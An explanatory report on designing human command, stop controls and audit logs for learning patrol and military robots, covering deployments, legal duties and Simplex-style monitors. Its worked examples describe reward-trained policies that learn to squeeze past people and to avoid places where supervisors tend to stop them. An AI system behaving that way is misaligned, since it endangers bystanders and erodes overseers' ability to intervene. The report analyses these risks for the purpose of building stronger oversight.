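# Building human command and audit trails into learning robots used by public authorities

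## Learning robots, the authorities that use them, and what "built in" means

A learning robot is a machine whose behaviour comes at least partly from a model trained on data, rather than entirely from rules written by an engineer. Public authorities (police forces, armies, border agencies and city services) have begun to buy and test these robots. They use them under legal powers that carry legal duties, so somebody has to answer for what a robot does. This is fairly simple with a human officer, who takes orders, can question them, writes reports and can appear before a court. A robot can do none of this, so its designers have to supply a substitute, which has two parts. The first is human command, which means that identified people have the authority and the practical ability to set the robot's task and limits, to change them, and to stop the robot. The second is an audit trail, a set of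 linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct who ordered what, what the robot did, and which software controlled it.

### What authorities use in 2026, and who decides

Many of the police robots on the street in 2026 direct traffic. On 1 May the police of Hangzhou, in eastern China, put 15 of them at junctions around the West Lake and in the main shopping districts. Hangzhou government's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes a figure in police uniform, 1.88 metres tall, that rolls on four wheels. Its software detects riders who have no helmet or have stopped past the line, and a polite, recorded-sounding voice asks them to correct it. If a rider ignores three reminders, the system files the evidence and sends it to a police early-warning centre. The robot cannot fine or detain anyone. A human at the centre decides what happens next, as Popa reports in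 *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026).

Reporters have watched these robots at work, but the evidence for their effect is weaker. By the end of June the police credited the squad with 647.7 hours of service and more than 25,000 warnings, or one every minute and 43 seconds. These figures do not fit together well. 25,000 warnings in 647.7 hours is one every 93 seconds, and 15 robots working the eight to nine hours a day that Popa gives would pass 647.7 hours within a week. In September, after an upgrade, the Italian news agency LaPresse (2026) relayed a police count of over 230,000 deterred violations and a fall of 30 to 50 per cent in the pressure on officers at peak hours. Neither figure comes with a method, and it is hard to see how anyone would count the riders who would have stopped anyway.

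Shenzhen, in the south, has a wider mix of machines. Police in its Bantian district run a "robot police station" with humanoids, wheeled and four-legged robots, drones and driverless patrol cars. *坂田机器人警务站正式投用 智能警务装备列装，与真人警力高效协同* (解 and 全, 2026) reported on 10 July that the station was in service; NDTV Profit (2026) presented it as a new launch in September, based partly on social media posts. According to the July report, commanders watch live video from the robots on a large screen and issue orders. The report also lists recognising abnormal behaviour among the station's tasks, but gives no figure for how often the recognition is right. Elsewhere in the city, the traffic police have four-legged robots that walk regular routes and record violations automatically, according to *从单一装备到“成建制战队”，深圳交警正式启用“机警战队”* (覃, 2026). In Shanghai, two humanoids work as auxiliary police at a crossing, according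 to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* (2026). These jobs are modest for now, though Xinhua's *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen* (2026) mentions alcohol checkpoints and evidence collection as possible later uses in Bantian.

The American record is longer and gives reason for modest expectations. The non-profit newsroom Proof News found at least 21 deployments of security robots on public and private sites since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Its investigation, published by 404 Media as *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, gives some of the reasons. At San Antonio's airport, the robot did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. In Dublin, Ohio, a robot patrolled from 25 July 2025 to 12 May 2026 (WOSU, 2026), and according to the city it identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or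 arrests. Other robots were withdrawn for non-technical reasons. Salem, Oregon, had no more money for its robots, and New York's police returned a robot dog in 2021 after a public outcry.

Armies are at an earlier stage, at least with humanoids. Reuters' September 2026 analysis, *From dance floor to war*, draws on more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, patents, academic studies and company documents, which show real interest. In one study, a military university modelled an assault on a building by two teams with six robots between them, using equipment that its researchers expect in five to ten years. The study did not specify rules of engagement or how the robots would handle civilians. Reuters found no evidence that an operational Chinese unit has an armed humanoid, and could not establish whether anyone had filled the army's tenders for humanoids. The state-owned arms maker Norinco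 says that a human can steer its Fuxi humanoid remotely, but this claim does not establish how soldiers would use it.

The principle that robots observe and humans decide, which a commentary in Observer sees in all such deployments from Dubai to New York, is roughly right for arrests and the use of force but wrong for smaller decisions. The Hangzhou system chooses when to address a rider, and it issues a warning about every minute and a half, so an officer is unlikely to be approving each one. A patrol robot also has to decide, many times a second, where to put its feet and how close to pass a pushchair. Much of the harm that an unarmed robot can do comes from such small choices. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping centre rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy without anyone having decided that it should.

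### The control stack, from the motors up

A robot's movements are produced by several layers of hardware and software, which engineers together call the control stack. In an invented example, a police force uses a four-legged patrol robot that walks at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace for a person. It carries cameras and a loudspeaker but no weapon. One supervisor at a control station is responsible for watching four of these robots and can override them.

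The motors are at the bottom, three in each leg and twelve in all. Each motor turns electric current into torque (turning force), and a sensor at the joint measures the joint's angle and speed.

Above them runs the motor controller, a fast program that corrects every joint 500 times a second. In its simplest form it applies one formula:

torque = *k*₁ × (wanted angle − actual angle) − *k*₂ × joint speed

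The first term pulls the joint towards its target angle, and the second damps the movement so the leg does not overshoot. An engineer chose *k*₁ and *k*₂ and can explain the choice. The controller also calculates the joint angles that will carry out a given step and keep the robot upright.

The learned policy, a trained model, sits one layer higher. Ten times a second, it takes in camera images, the robot's posture and the current instruction. It then proposes how fast and in which direction the body should move, and where the feet should land next. Between proposals, the robot covers 15 centimetres and the motor controller runs 50 times. In many legged robots, a trained network instead sets the joint angles directly, usually more than ten times a second, so less of the stack consists of readable formulas.

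A task planner turns an order such as "patrol the north side of the station until six" into a series of waypoints and sends them to the policy one at a time. The planner may be ordinary code or a language model. The control station is at the top, with its screens, radio link and supervisor's controls.

| Layer of the example robot | How often it acts | Distance walked in between | Written or learned |
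|---|---|---|---|
| Control station | when the supervisor acts | varies | a person decides |
| Task planner | about once a second | 1.5 m | either |
| Learned policy | 10 times a second | 15 cm | learned |
| Motor controller | 500 times a second | 3 mm | written |
| Motors | continuously | none | hardware |

Four robots produce 40 proposals a second, or about 1.15 million in an eight-hour shift, so nobody can approve them one by one. Instead, the supervisor has to set limits beforehand and be able to intervene when something goes wrong.

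The term "learning robot" seldom means that everything in the robot is learned. The Hangzhou robots perform eight kinds of traffic gesture in time with the signals, using a stored library that follows a ministry standard. Anyone with access can look up the "stop" gesture. The robots converse using a large language model and detect violations using visual recognition, and neither of these functions has such a library.

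### How a policy learns

Engineers have three main ways of producing a learned policy, and they often combine them.

In learning from demonstrations, people steer the robot through the task while it records its sensor readings and the person's actions. Engineers then adjust the policy's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its output in each recorded situation is as close as possible to the person's action, typically by minimising the sum of the squared differences. The method needs a great many recordings, which is presumably why the Chinese army, as Reuters found, budgeted about $300,000 in June 2026 for a system to collect and label camera, radar and motion data for humanoids. Its known weakness is drift, in which a small mistake puts the robot slightly off any demonstrated path, where the policy has less to go on and its next mistake tends to be larger. In the worst case the total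 error grows with the square of the number of steps, and the example robot takes 600 policy steps a minute.

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, needs no demonstrator. Engineers write a reward, a score for each step, and the training program adjusts the policy to raise the expected total. The total usually has the form *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Most trials take place in simulation, where a robot can fall a million times without damaging hardware.

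The reward defines what the robot is scored on, but not how it should achieve a high score. Suppose, ignoring γ, that the patrol robot earns 1 point for every metre along its route and loses 50 for touching a person. It meets a queue across the pavement. If it squeezes through, it has a one-in-ten chance of touching someone, so it loses 5 points on average. Going round takes eight seconds, in which it could have walked 12 metres further along its route, so it forgoes 12 points. Training will therefore favour squeezing through, even though the engineers who chose both numbers wrote no rule about queues.

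A more recent method uses a large vision-language-action model. Developers take a model already trained on a huge stock of images and text and train it further on robot recordings, until it produces movements as well as words. A robot with such a policy can take instructions in plain language, including ones that nobody demonstrated. However, part of its behaviour comes from data that the authority never saw and the robot's maker may not have chosen.

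All three methods produce a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To produce a movement, the computer multiplies the sensor readings by these numbers, adds up the results, and repeats the operation through many layers. In an older robot, an investigator could find a line of code that said, in effect, "if a person is closer than one metre, stop", and could check whether the robot obeyed it. In a learned policy, each parameter contributes to a vast range of movements, and none of them represents the one-metre rule. Engineers can still feed the same readings into the same version and see whether it proposes the same movement, or move a pedestrian in the image and see what changes. These tests give evidence of how the policy tends to behave, but the results may not hold in new surroundings. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI decision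 systems can perform "miserably" outside the range of their training data.

### Command and monitoring, audit trail and explanation

A supervisor who can see what a robot is doing is monitoring it, but commanding it also requires the authority and the ability to change what it does in time. Live video is easy to install and looks impressive, so it is easy to confuse monitoring with command. 解 and 全 report both a screen and the issuing of orders in Bantian, so there is some command there. They do not establish whether a commander can stop a robot while it is moving, or which officer is accountable for it.

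An essay on the Polish site Spider's Web offers a good hypothetical test case, set in the war in Ukraine. An operator marks a vehicle on a screen and a drone takes over the tracking. The vehicle turns, and a civilian appears next to it. Can the operator see the change and call off the attack, and what does the drone do if the signal drops? The essay cites Kaja Kowalczewska of the University of Wrocław, who holds that tracking a target a human has identified and approved is fundamentally different from letting the system choose one. Her distinction is sound for the moment of approval, but command also has to cover the seconds afterwards, when even a sharp camera picture is no use to an operator who cannot call off the attack.

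Audit trails also differ from explanations. Suppose the patrol robot stands in a shop doorway for 40 seconds and a customer cannot get out. A good audit trail would let an outsider establish which officer ordered the patrol, which version of the policy was running, that it proposed standing still 400 times in a row, and that the supervisor did not step in. That is enough to start assigning responsibility, but it does not show why the policy proposed standing still. The policy may have misclassified a reflection in the glass as an approaching person, which engineers might discover later by replaying the images. A vision-language-action model could also generate a fluent explanation on request, but that explanation need not match the computation that kept the robot still, so an authority that has only such explanations does not have an audit trail.

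Footage of the public also can't replace a record of the robot's own actions. Salem's robots photographed cars and number plates and shared the data with police, but those data contain little about the robots. After the 2016 accident, the manufacturer, Knightscope, said that its robot had veered to avoid the boy and that he had run backwards into it. This may well be true, but to check it, an outsider would need the robot's path, sensor readings and commands from those seconds.

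### Three tests of "built in"

Command and record-keeping are built in when the designers make them part of the robot's control system and training before it enters service. Three tests determine whether they have done so.

Every action must pass a point where people can intervene. People need not approve each action, which would be impossible at 40 proposals a second, but the point must lie outside the learned policy and on the only route to the motors. In the patrol robot, it lies between the policy and the motor controller, where a checking layer can check every proposal against the supervisor's limits and block it. A robot fails this test if "stop" reaches the policy only as another input. It will probably stop, because it learned to do so in training, but nothing outside the policy forces it to.

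Training must also have taken intervention into account. A policy trained only on uninterrupted walks will face an unfamiliar situation when a supervisor steers the robot into a side street and hands control back. The reward matters too, because at 1 point per metre the patrol robot misses out on 45 points during a 30-second stop, nearly as many as it loses for touching a person. If simulated supervisors tend to stop the robot in certain places, training under that reward will push the policy to avoid those places, whatever the patrol order requires. A retrofit, meaning a function added once the robot is in service, can provide a stop button, but changing what the policy has already learned requires retraining.

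Finally, the records must link each action to an order and to a software version. Hangzhou's robots went through four rounds of upgrades before May and another by September. If a rider disputes a warning from May, the software that issued it may therefore no longer be running anywhere. For the patrol robot, a usable entry would link the movement at a given tenth of a second to the patrol order in force at the time, the officer who gave it, any override, and the exact versions of the policy and the checking layer. If separate systems record the order and the movement, and their clocks differ by two seconds, an investigator may be wrong by three metres about where the robot was when the order was given.

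## Turning legal duties into requirements that can be tested

A police force has the most influence over a robot before it signs the contract. After that, every new log field or faster stop costs extra, and some changes mean retraining the robot's policy. So before signing, the force writes a specification, a list of properties that the maker agrees to deliver and the force can check. Many of these properties start out as legal duties, which are usually worded too loosely to check. If the contract only obliges the maker to let people intervene, the maker can fit a stop button that takes five seconds to work, in which time the patrol robot walks 7.5 metres. If the contract instead requires the robot to stand still within 0.9 seconds of the button press, the force can measure whether it does.

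### Which robots the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules on oversight and logs, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The rules divide duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A police force is normally a deployer, but if it builds its own robot, it is also the provider.

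The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendment left this exemption unchanged. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, the Act can apply if an army lends a robot to the police for a search in the city, which is no longer a military use.

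A robot can be high-risk because of the kind of product it is. This happens when an AI system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws that the Act lists, and that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. A walking policy probably counts as a safety component, because the July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), includes any component whose failure would endanger health and safety.

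The same amendment moved machinery, the category that includes most robots, to a section of the list where almost none of the AI Act applies directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's design rules, including those on logs and oversight, and the provider's duty to keep logs. They need not reflect Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties. A police force whose robot is high-risk only as machinery would therefore have no duty under the AI Act to give it a trained supervisor, even though the maker would have to design the robot for one.

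Some police robots are exempt even from this. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), does not cover machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". A four-legged robot that the maker also sells to warehouses is covered, but one designed for the police from the start is not, so it cannot qualify as high-risk through the machinery rules. This is odd, because the robot meant for use among the public then has fewer product rules to meet than the warehouse robot. Lawyers could argue either way about a standard robot with special police software.

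The way the police use a robot can also make it high-risk. Annex III of the AI Act lists these uses, which for police include identifying people remotely by their faces, inferring emotions, judging the reliability of evidence and assessing how likely someone is to offend. The patrol robot does none of this, so it is probably not high-risk under Annex III. If the force adds software that compares recorded faces with a watch list, that software will be high-risk. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions. The recognition of abnormal behaviour at Shenzhen's robot police station would be harder to classify, because its status may depend on whether the software assesses individuals or only flags events such as a fall.

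One robot may therefore come under two sets of rules. Sidley's *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption* reaches a similar conclusion about surgical robots, whose arm movements may come under machinery law while their image analysis stays under the AI Act.

The start dates have also moved, to 2 December 2027 for duties covering the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those covering products. High-risk systems intended for public authorities that are already in service when these duties start have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Commission's guidance on classification should arrive by the end of 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Physical AI*. A force that orders a robot before the guidance arrives cannot be sure which duties will apply. The safest course is to write the substance of the AI Act's articles on oversight and logs into the contract, so that they bind the maker however the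 robot is classified.

### What the European duties require

The July amendment did not change the wording of these articles. Article 14, which covers command, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, decide not to use it, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Most of this carries over to robots easily, but reversal does not, because nobody can undo a physical action such as stepping on someone's foot. The ability to stop therefore matters far more for a moving robot, and "reverse" applies mainly to paperwork, such as a warning issued to the wrong rider.

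Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An officer who must call a sergeant before stopping the robot arguably lacks that authority.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include details such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. The maker and buyer of a walking robot have to work out which events are relevant. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

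The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific. Under its Annex III, a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and these data must remain available for one year. A separate log must trace interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. It is debatable whether a policy counts as "self-evolving" if the maker freezes its parameters before delivery. Both records serve only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the regulation. Someone the robot knocks over cannot use the regulation to obtain them, so a public authority that wants an audit trail for complaints and court cases has to specify it separately.

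The same annex requires a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery. The supervisor must receive information from the machine remotely, including alerts about dangerous situations, and must be able to stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communication equipment, presents this as a requirement for safe remote stopping. The regulation also prohibits a machine from operating when its supervisory function is off. It leaves open how many seconds of lost radio contact count as "off" for the patrol robot.

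European police also come under the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive on personal data. Article 25 requires logs whenever an automated system collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the logs must make it possible to establish the reason, the date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data. An investigator could find out which officer watched the patrol robot's video at ten past three. The directive does not require a record of who sent the robot there or what its policy proposed, and it sets no minimum period for keeping the logs.

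### American rules on weapons and police equipment

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers weapon systems but not unarmed platforms. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". They must also ensure that the weapon completes its engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else breaks off or requests further input. Engineers can test the time and area limits because someone enters both before the mission, but they can test "appropriate" only after someone decides what it means for the weapon at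 hand.

Congress may turn some of this policy into law. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a June Senate draft under which commanders would exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force. In July the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) published statements on a House bill to keep a human decision-maker in the loop whenever lethal force is involved. Neither phrase specifies how quickly an operator must be able to call off an attack, which an engineer would need to know.

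California's Assembly Bill 481, in force since 2022, regulates police purchases but requires no design features. Before a police force acquires or uses listed equipment, its governing body (a city council, for instance) must approve a written policy at a public meeting. The policy must describe the equipment's capabilities, authorised uses, cost and required training, and state who oversees compliance. Each year the force must report how it used the equipment, what complaints it received and what its internal audits found. The list includes unmanned, "remotely piloted" ground and aerial vehicles. A robot that walks its own route fits this wording less well than one that an officer steers, although a council could treat both alike. The law is useful here because it requires an early decision about purpose. If the policy authorises patrols but not crowd control, the specification can list the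 permitted orders accordingly. Other states have gone less far, and Mintz (2026), another law firm, considers a pending Massachusetts bill the most advanced state proposal on the responsible use of robots.

### Human operators, armed robots and the case for autonomy

*Police Robots*, a framework from the Policing Project at New York University's law school, is more concrete about command than most of these laws. Under its *Accountability* section, human operators would decide where a robot patrols and how it deals with people, and the system would automatically record their commands. The robot could still avoid obstacles by itself. The operators would need "a reasonable degree of control", but the Policing Project admits in a footnote that courts have probably not yet defined how much that is.

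Only human operators who identify themselves could hold a conversation through the robot, which would rule out the Hangzhou robots' use of a language model to chat. Vendors would also need a way to disable robots that police use unlawfully. This is a sensible sanction, but it would give a private company a stop control over a police robot. The specification should therefore name who at the company may use that control and require the robot to log the command. It should also require the robot to reach its safe state, because a patrol robot that loses power halfway across a road is a hazard even if the police force has broken the law.

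The Policing Project's *Force* calls for a moratorium on the use of force by police robots, including less-lethal force. It argues that police oversight is too weak and that there is too little research on how armed robots affect people and their rights. It also lists opponents' fears, such as that officers will use force more readily against a figure on a screen or that someone will hack the robot. Under a separate rule, a robot should not intentionally touch people or block their way, except in rescues or to keep them from a hazard. Testers cannot measure a learned policy's intention, so the specification would need a measurable limit, such as a maximum of ten seconds in an occupied doorway.

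The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, focuses on weapons. It argues that cities should not buy armed drones or robots, and that multi-purpose ones should be restricted from causing harm. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (November 2026) argued for a ban and wrote that no laws protect Americans from armed police robots. This slightly overstates the situation in California, where AB 481 requires a public vote, although that vote can approve a weapon.

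States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where they decide by consensus. At the November 2026 session, Guariglia reports, experts warned that few rules exist for these weapons even though the technology has advanced rapidly. The convention deals with armed conflict, so even a strong treaty would give a police force little guidance on an unarmed patrol robot.

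People who want to give police more freedom to use armed robots usually cite emergencies. A robot can confront an active shooter without putting an officer in the line of fire, as in Dallas in 2016, when police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a robot. Some would allow only less-lethal weapons, arguing that an officer at a safe distance has less need of a gun. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took this position when he vetoed Assembly Bill 2681 on armed robots, which Mintz notes had passed both chambers unanimously. Police Magazine quotes Newsom's example of remotely operated robots that use less-lethal force to drive armed suspects out of a barricaded building.

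These arguments support armed robots under close human control, while the argument for autonomy is mostly about time and radio contact. A person who must approve every shot is too slow against a salvo of missiles, and Directive 3000.09 exempts certain supervised defensive systems from senior review. If an enemy jams the link, a robot that needs permission can do nothing. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has also argued that a machine with no need to protect itself can hold its fire longer than a frightened soldier. On this view, a commander who sets the type of target, the area and the time in advance has already exercised judgment, and requiring approval for each action causes delay without adding more judgment.

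Much depends on whether limits set in advance still fit the situation when the robot acts. They usually do when a robot is choosing its steps on a pavement, which is why even the Policing Project lets robots avoid obstacles on their own. Such limits are much less reliable for force against people, because a civilian can walk up to a target seconds after it is approved.

### From a duty to a number

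To turn a duty into a requirement, the force has to decide what to measure, when the measurement starts and ends, what limit the result must meet, and under which conditions. It should base the limit on the harm the duty is meant to prevent.

Organisations often measure a system's performance without setting a threshold, or set only a relative one such as "better than baseline". *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the typical gaps in compliance with the AI Act. The software it describes reads compliance questionnaires and sorts such gaps into types. On 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, it scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 means no missed gaps and no false alarms. It scored 1 for log retention, because it only had to compare the stated period with the Act's six months. The test was small, but a legal duty is easier to check when the law itself gives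 a number.

EU law normally leaves such numbers to technical standards, and these are late, which is one reason why legislators postponed the high-risk duties. For now, the force has to choose most of the numbers itself. It might put these four lines in the patrol robot's specification:

| Duty | Number in the source | Requirement for the patrol robot |
|---|---|---|
| People can stop it in a safe state (AI Act, Article 14) | none | stands still within 0.9 seconds and 1 metre of the button press; sits within 2.4 seconds |
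| People decide where it goes (Policing Project's proposal) | none | stops and asks before moving more than 2 metres off the ordered route |
| It records events automatically (AI Act, Article 12) | none | clocks agree within 0.1 seconds; no gap longer than 0.2 seconds |
| Provider and deployer keep the logs (AI Act, Articles 19 and 26) | at least 6 months | 18 months for commands and movements |

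The stopping time starts from a distance. The force decides that the robot may travel at most one metre after the supervisor presses stop, roughly the space between it and the next person on a busy pavement. The distance it covers is

distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before it starts to brake, and *a* its deceleration. Suppose the robot can slow down by 3 metres per second every second on dry ground. From 1.5 metres a second, braking takes half a second and 37.5 centimetres. That leaves 62.5 centimetres for the delay in the radio link and the software, or about 0.4 seconds. Delay and braking together make 0.9 seconds, and sitting down takes another 1.5.

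On wet paving the robot may brake only half as hard. With the same delay, it would then take 1.4 seconds and 1.35 metres to stop, exceeding both the time and distance limits. A faster radio link would not be enough, because braking alone takes one second. The force could instead limit the robot to 0.75 metres a second in rain, so that it again stops in 0.9 seconds, after about 49 centimetres. The specification must also state how often the robot may fail. If the limit is one failed stop in a hundred, the maker needs 299 test stops in a row without a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence. These figures exclude the time a supervisor takes to notice a problem, and two seconds of inattention add three metres.

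The duty to let people decide where the robot goes needs a boundary between choosing a route and avoiding an obstacle. The Policing Project names both but gives no distance that separates them. If the robot may move up to two metres to either side of the ordered route, it can go around a pushchair by itself but has to ask before it crosses the street to get past a queue. To keep within that limit, the robot has to know where it is. Satellite positioning between tall buildings can be wrong by several metres, so the specification also needs a maximum position error, perhaps half a metre. A narrower limit gives people more command over the route but makes the robot stop to ask more often. If four robots each ask for permission every two minutes, their supervisor gets a request every 30 seconds and will probably start approving them unread.

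For automatic recording, the force first lists the relevant events: every order, stop, takeover, blocked proposal, loss of contact and software change, and any contact with a person. Driouich and colleagues supply a useful minimum for each entry: the system's identity, the time, the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags, all linked to the software version. The clock limit of 0.1 seconds is based on the robot's speed, since it walks 15 centimetres in that time. A requirement to record 99.99 per cent of all proposals would still allow 115 to go missing in a shift, because four robots make about 1.15 million. If all the missing entries came from one robot in one stretch, the log would have a gap of 11.5 seconds, in which the robot could walk 17 metres and hit someone. A limit on the longest gap prevents this, and a serial number on each entry makes missing entries easy to spot.

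Log retention is the only one of the four duties for which the law sets a number, and that minimum may be too short. Suppose people have 12 months to complain about the police. A force that deletes its logs after six months can meet the AI Act's minimum and still have no logs to show someone who complains in the seventh. Keeping them for 18 months would cover the complaint period plus six months for an investigation. Video needs a shorter limit because it shows passers-by, and data protection law requires police to delete personal data they no longer need. The force might keep it for 30 days unless an incident or a complaint puts a hold on it. It should store the command records separately, so that deleting the video does not delete them, and in tamper-evident form, so that any later edits can be detected.

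## Placing a checking layer between the learned policy and the motors

The patrol robot's specification sets limits, such as two metres off the ordered route and ten seconds in an occupied doorway, but leaves open which part of the robot enforces them. Engineers can train the learned policy to respect the limits or leave enforcement to the checking layer outside the policy. The choice will matter to the police force for years, because engineers can change a number in a checking layer in minutes but have to retrain a policy to change what it has learned.

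### Inside the policy, outside it, or both

Engineers can build a limit into the policy during training, for example by subtracting points whenever the simulated robot breaks it. A policy that has learned to keep its distance starts a detour early, whereas a robot with only a limit outside the policy may walk straight up to a person and then halt. A limit inside the policy also needs no extra computing time on the street. However, Agarwal (2026) points out in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* that training on collision-free demonstrations depends on having ones that represent the hazard.

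The main weakness is that nothing forces a trained policy to comply. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, call safety a "soft objective" in such training, because the penalty for danger competes with the reward for finishing the task. In the example of the queue across the pavement, a penalty of 500 points instead of 50 would make the patrol robot go round. But if the detour were long enough or the risk of contact small enough, squeezing through would again score higher.

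Limits inside the policy are also hard to audit. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that nobody can audit, update or enforce an agent's built-in checks independently of the agent. Their paper is conceptual and deals with office software built on language models, but the argument applies at least as well to a robot. With a checking layer, an outsider can read the one-metre rule and see when it last changed.

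A limit outside the learned policy covers only what somebody has written as a rule about things the robot can measure. Nobody has a formula for "do not intimidate people", though the policy may learn some of this from good demonstrations.

The two approaches work best together. If the policy has learned to keep its distance, the checking layer seldom intervenes, and the force can tell from a sudden rise in interventions that something has changed in the policy or on the street.

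*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies written limits while the model is still generating a movement. In simulation, the robot avoided collisions in 82.8 per cent of cases and completed 81.6 per cent of its tasks. But the limits share software with the policy, and one faulty update could disable both, so a public authority would still want a separate check after this step.

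### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers guarded complicated controllers with simple ones long before robots learned from data. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the Simplex architecture began as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. In this design, a high-performance controller does the normal work but has no safety guarantee. A safe controller does much less, and engineers keep it simple enough to verify. A monitor switches to the safe controller when danger is near. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

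In the patrol robot, the learned policy is the high-performance controller. The safe controller can be a single command to stand still, which the motor controller carries out using formulas that engineers wrote and can check. This is an advantage over legged robots whose trained network sets the joint angles directly. In those robots, even standing upright depends on the network, so the monitor has no simple controller to switch to. The safe controller can be simple in aircraft too. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, whose safe controller is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

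Deciding when to switch is the difficult part. Suppose the patrol robot must not come within one metre of a person who is standing still. On dry ground it needs 37.5 centimetres to stop from 1.5 metres a second. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot may cover another 15 centimetres before the switch, so the monitor must switch when the robot is no closer than 1.53 metres. On wet paving, the robot needs 75 centimetres to stop, and the switching distance rises to 1.9 metres. A monitor that used the dry-ground switching distance in the rain would let the robot come within about 63 centimetres of the person.

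Although the safe controller is the simple part, proving that it is safe can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) offers a variant that doesn't require verifying this controller beforehand and allows it to contain errors. This is more useful for a drone, which can't stop in the air if its motors fail, than for a four-legged robot that can stand still.

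Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) describe a more practical drawback of the traditional version in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Once the monitor has switched to the safe controller, that controller stays in charge for good, so a patrol would end the first time a pedestrian triggered the switch. Their version returns control to the learned policy, which the patrol robot could do once the nearest person has been at least two metres away for a second. It also retrains the policy while the system is running. A police force should refuse that feature, because the policy would change during a patrol and the audit trail could not link a movement to a fixed software version.

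Simplex remains in use because it is still too hard to prove that an entire realistic learned system is safe before it enters service. For this reason, the research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) again uses Simplex as the basis for checks during operation.

### Written rules for weapons and missions

A Simplex monitor usually guards against physical danger, such as a crash. The roboticist Ronald Arkin applied a similar idea to law in the late 2000s. His ethical governor sits between the software that controls an armed robot's behaviour and the robot's actuators. When the software selects lethal force, the governor checks it against written prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, then checks whether the orders require the attack. If a prohibition applies or no order requires force, the governor blocks the weapon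 and reports which constraint was responsible.

In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where its orders permitted attacks. The control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because cemeteries counted as protected cultural property. In another, the governor searched for a weapon and release point that would spare a nearby hospital and an apartment block. It found a combination that did, but the attack might still have killed the people in a taxi. The governor allowed the attack based on a table of tolerable damage, whose values the designers had made up for the demonstration. People still have to decide how much damage to tolerate, though written rules let others see what they decided.

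The governor also depended on the robot being able to tell soldiers from civilians, which Arkin's group assumed would become possible. The patrol robot has no weapon, but its checking layer can copy the governor's default of taking no action and logging the reason when a check fails.

*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022), from the US Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon, applies written rules one level higher, to the whole mission. It represents a mission as a chart of goals that both a commander and a computer can read. Each goal can end in success, in final failure, or in a "constraint", meaning the robot has detected that carrying on would break a rule. Each ending leads to a next goal the commander has seen in advance.

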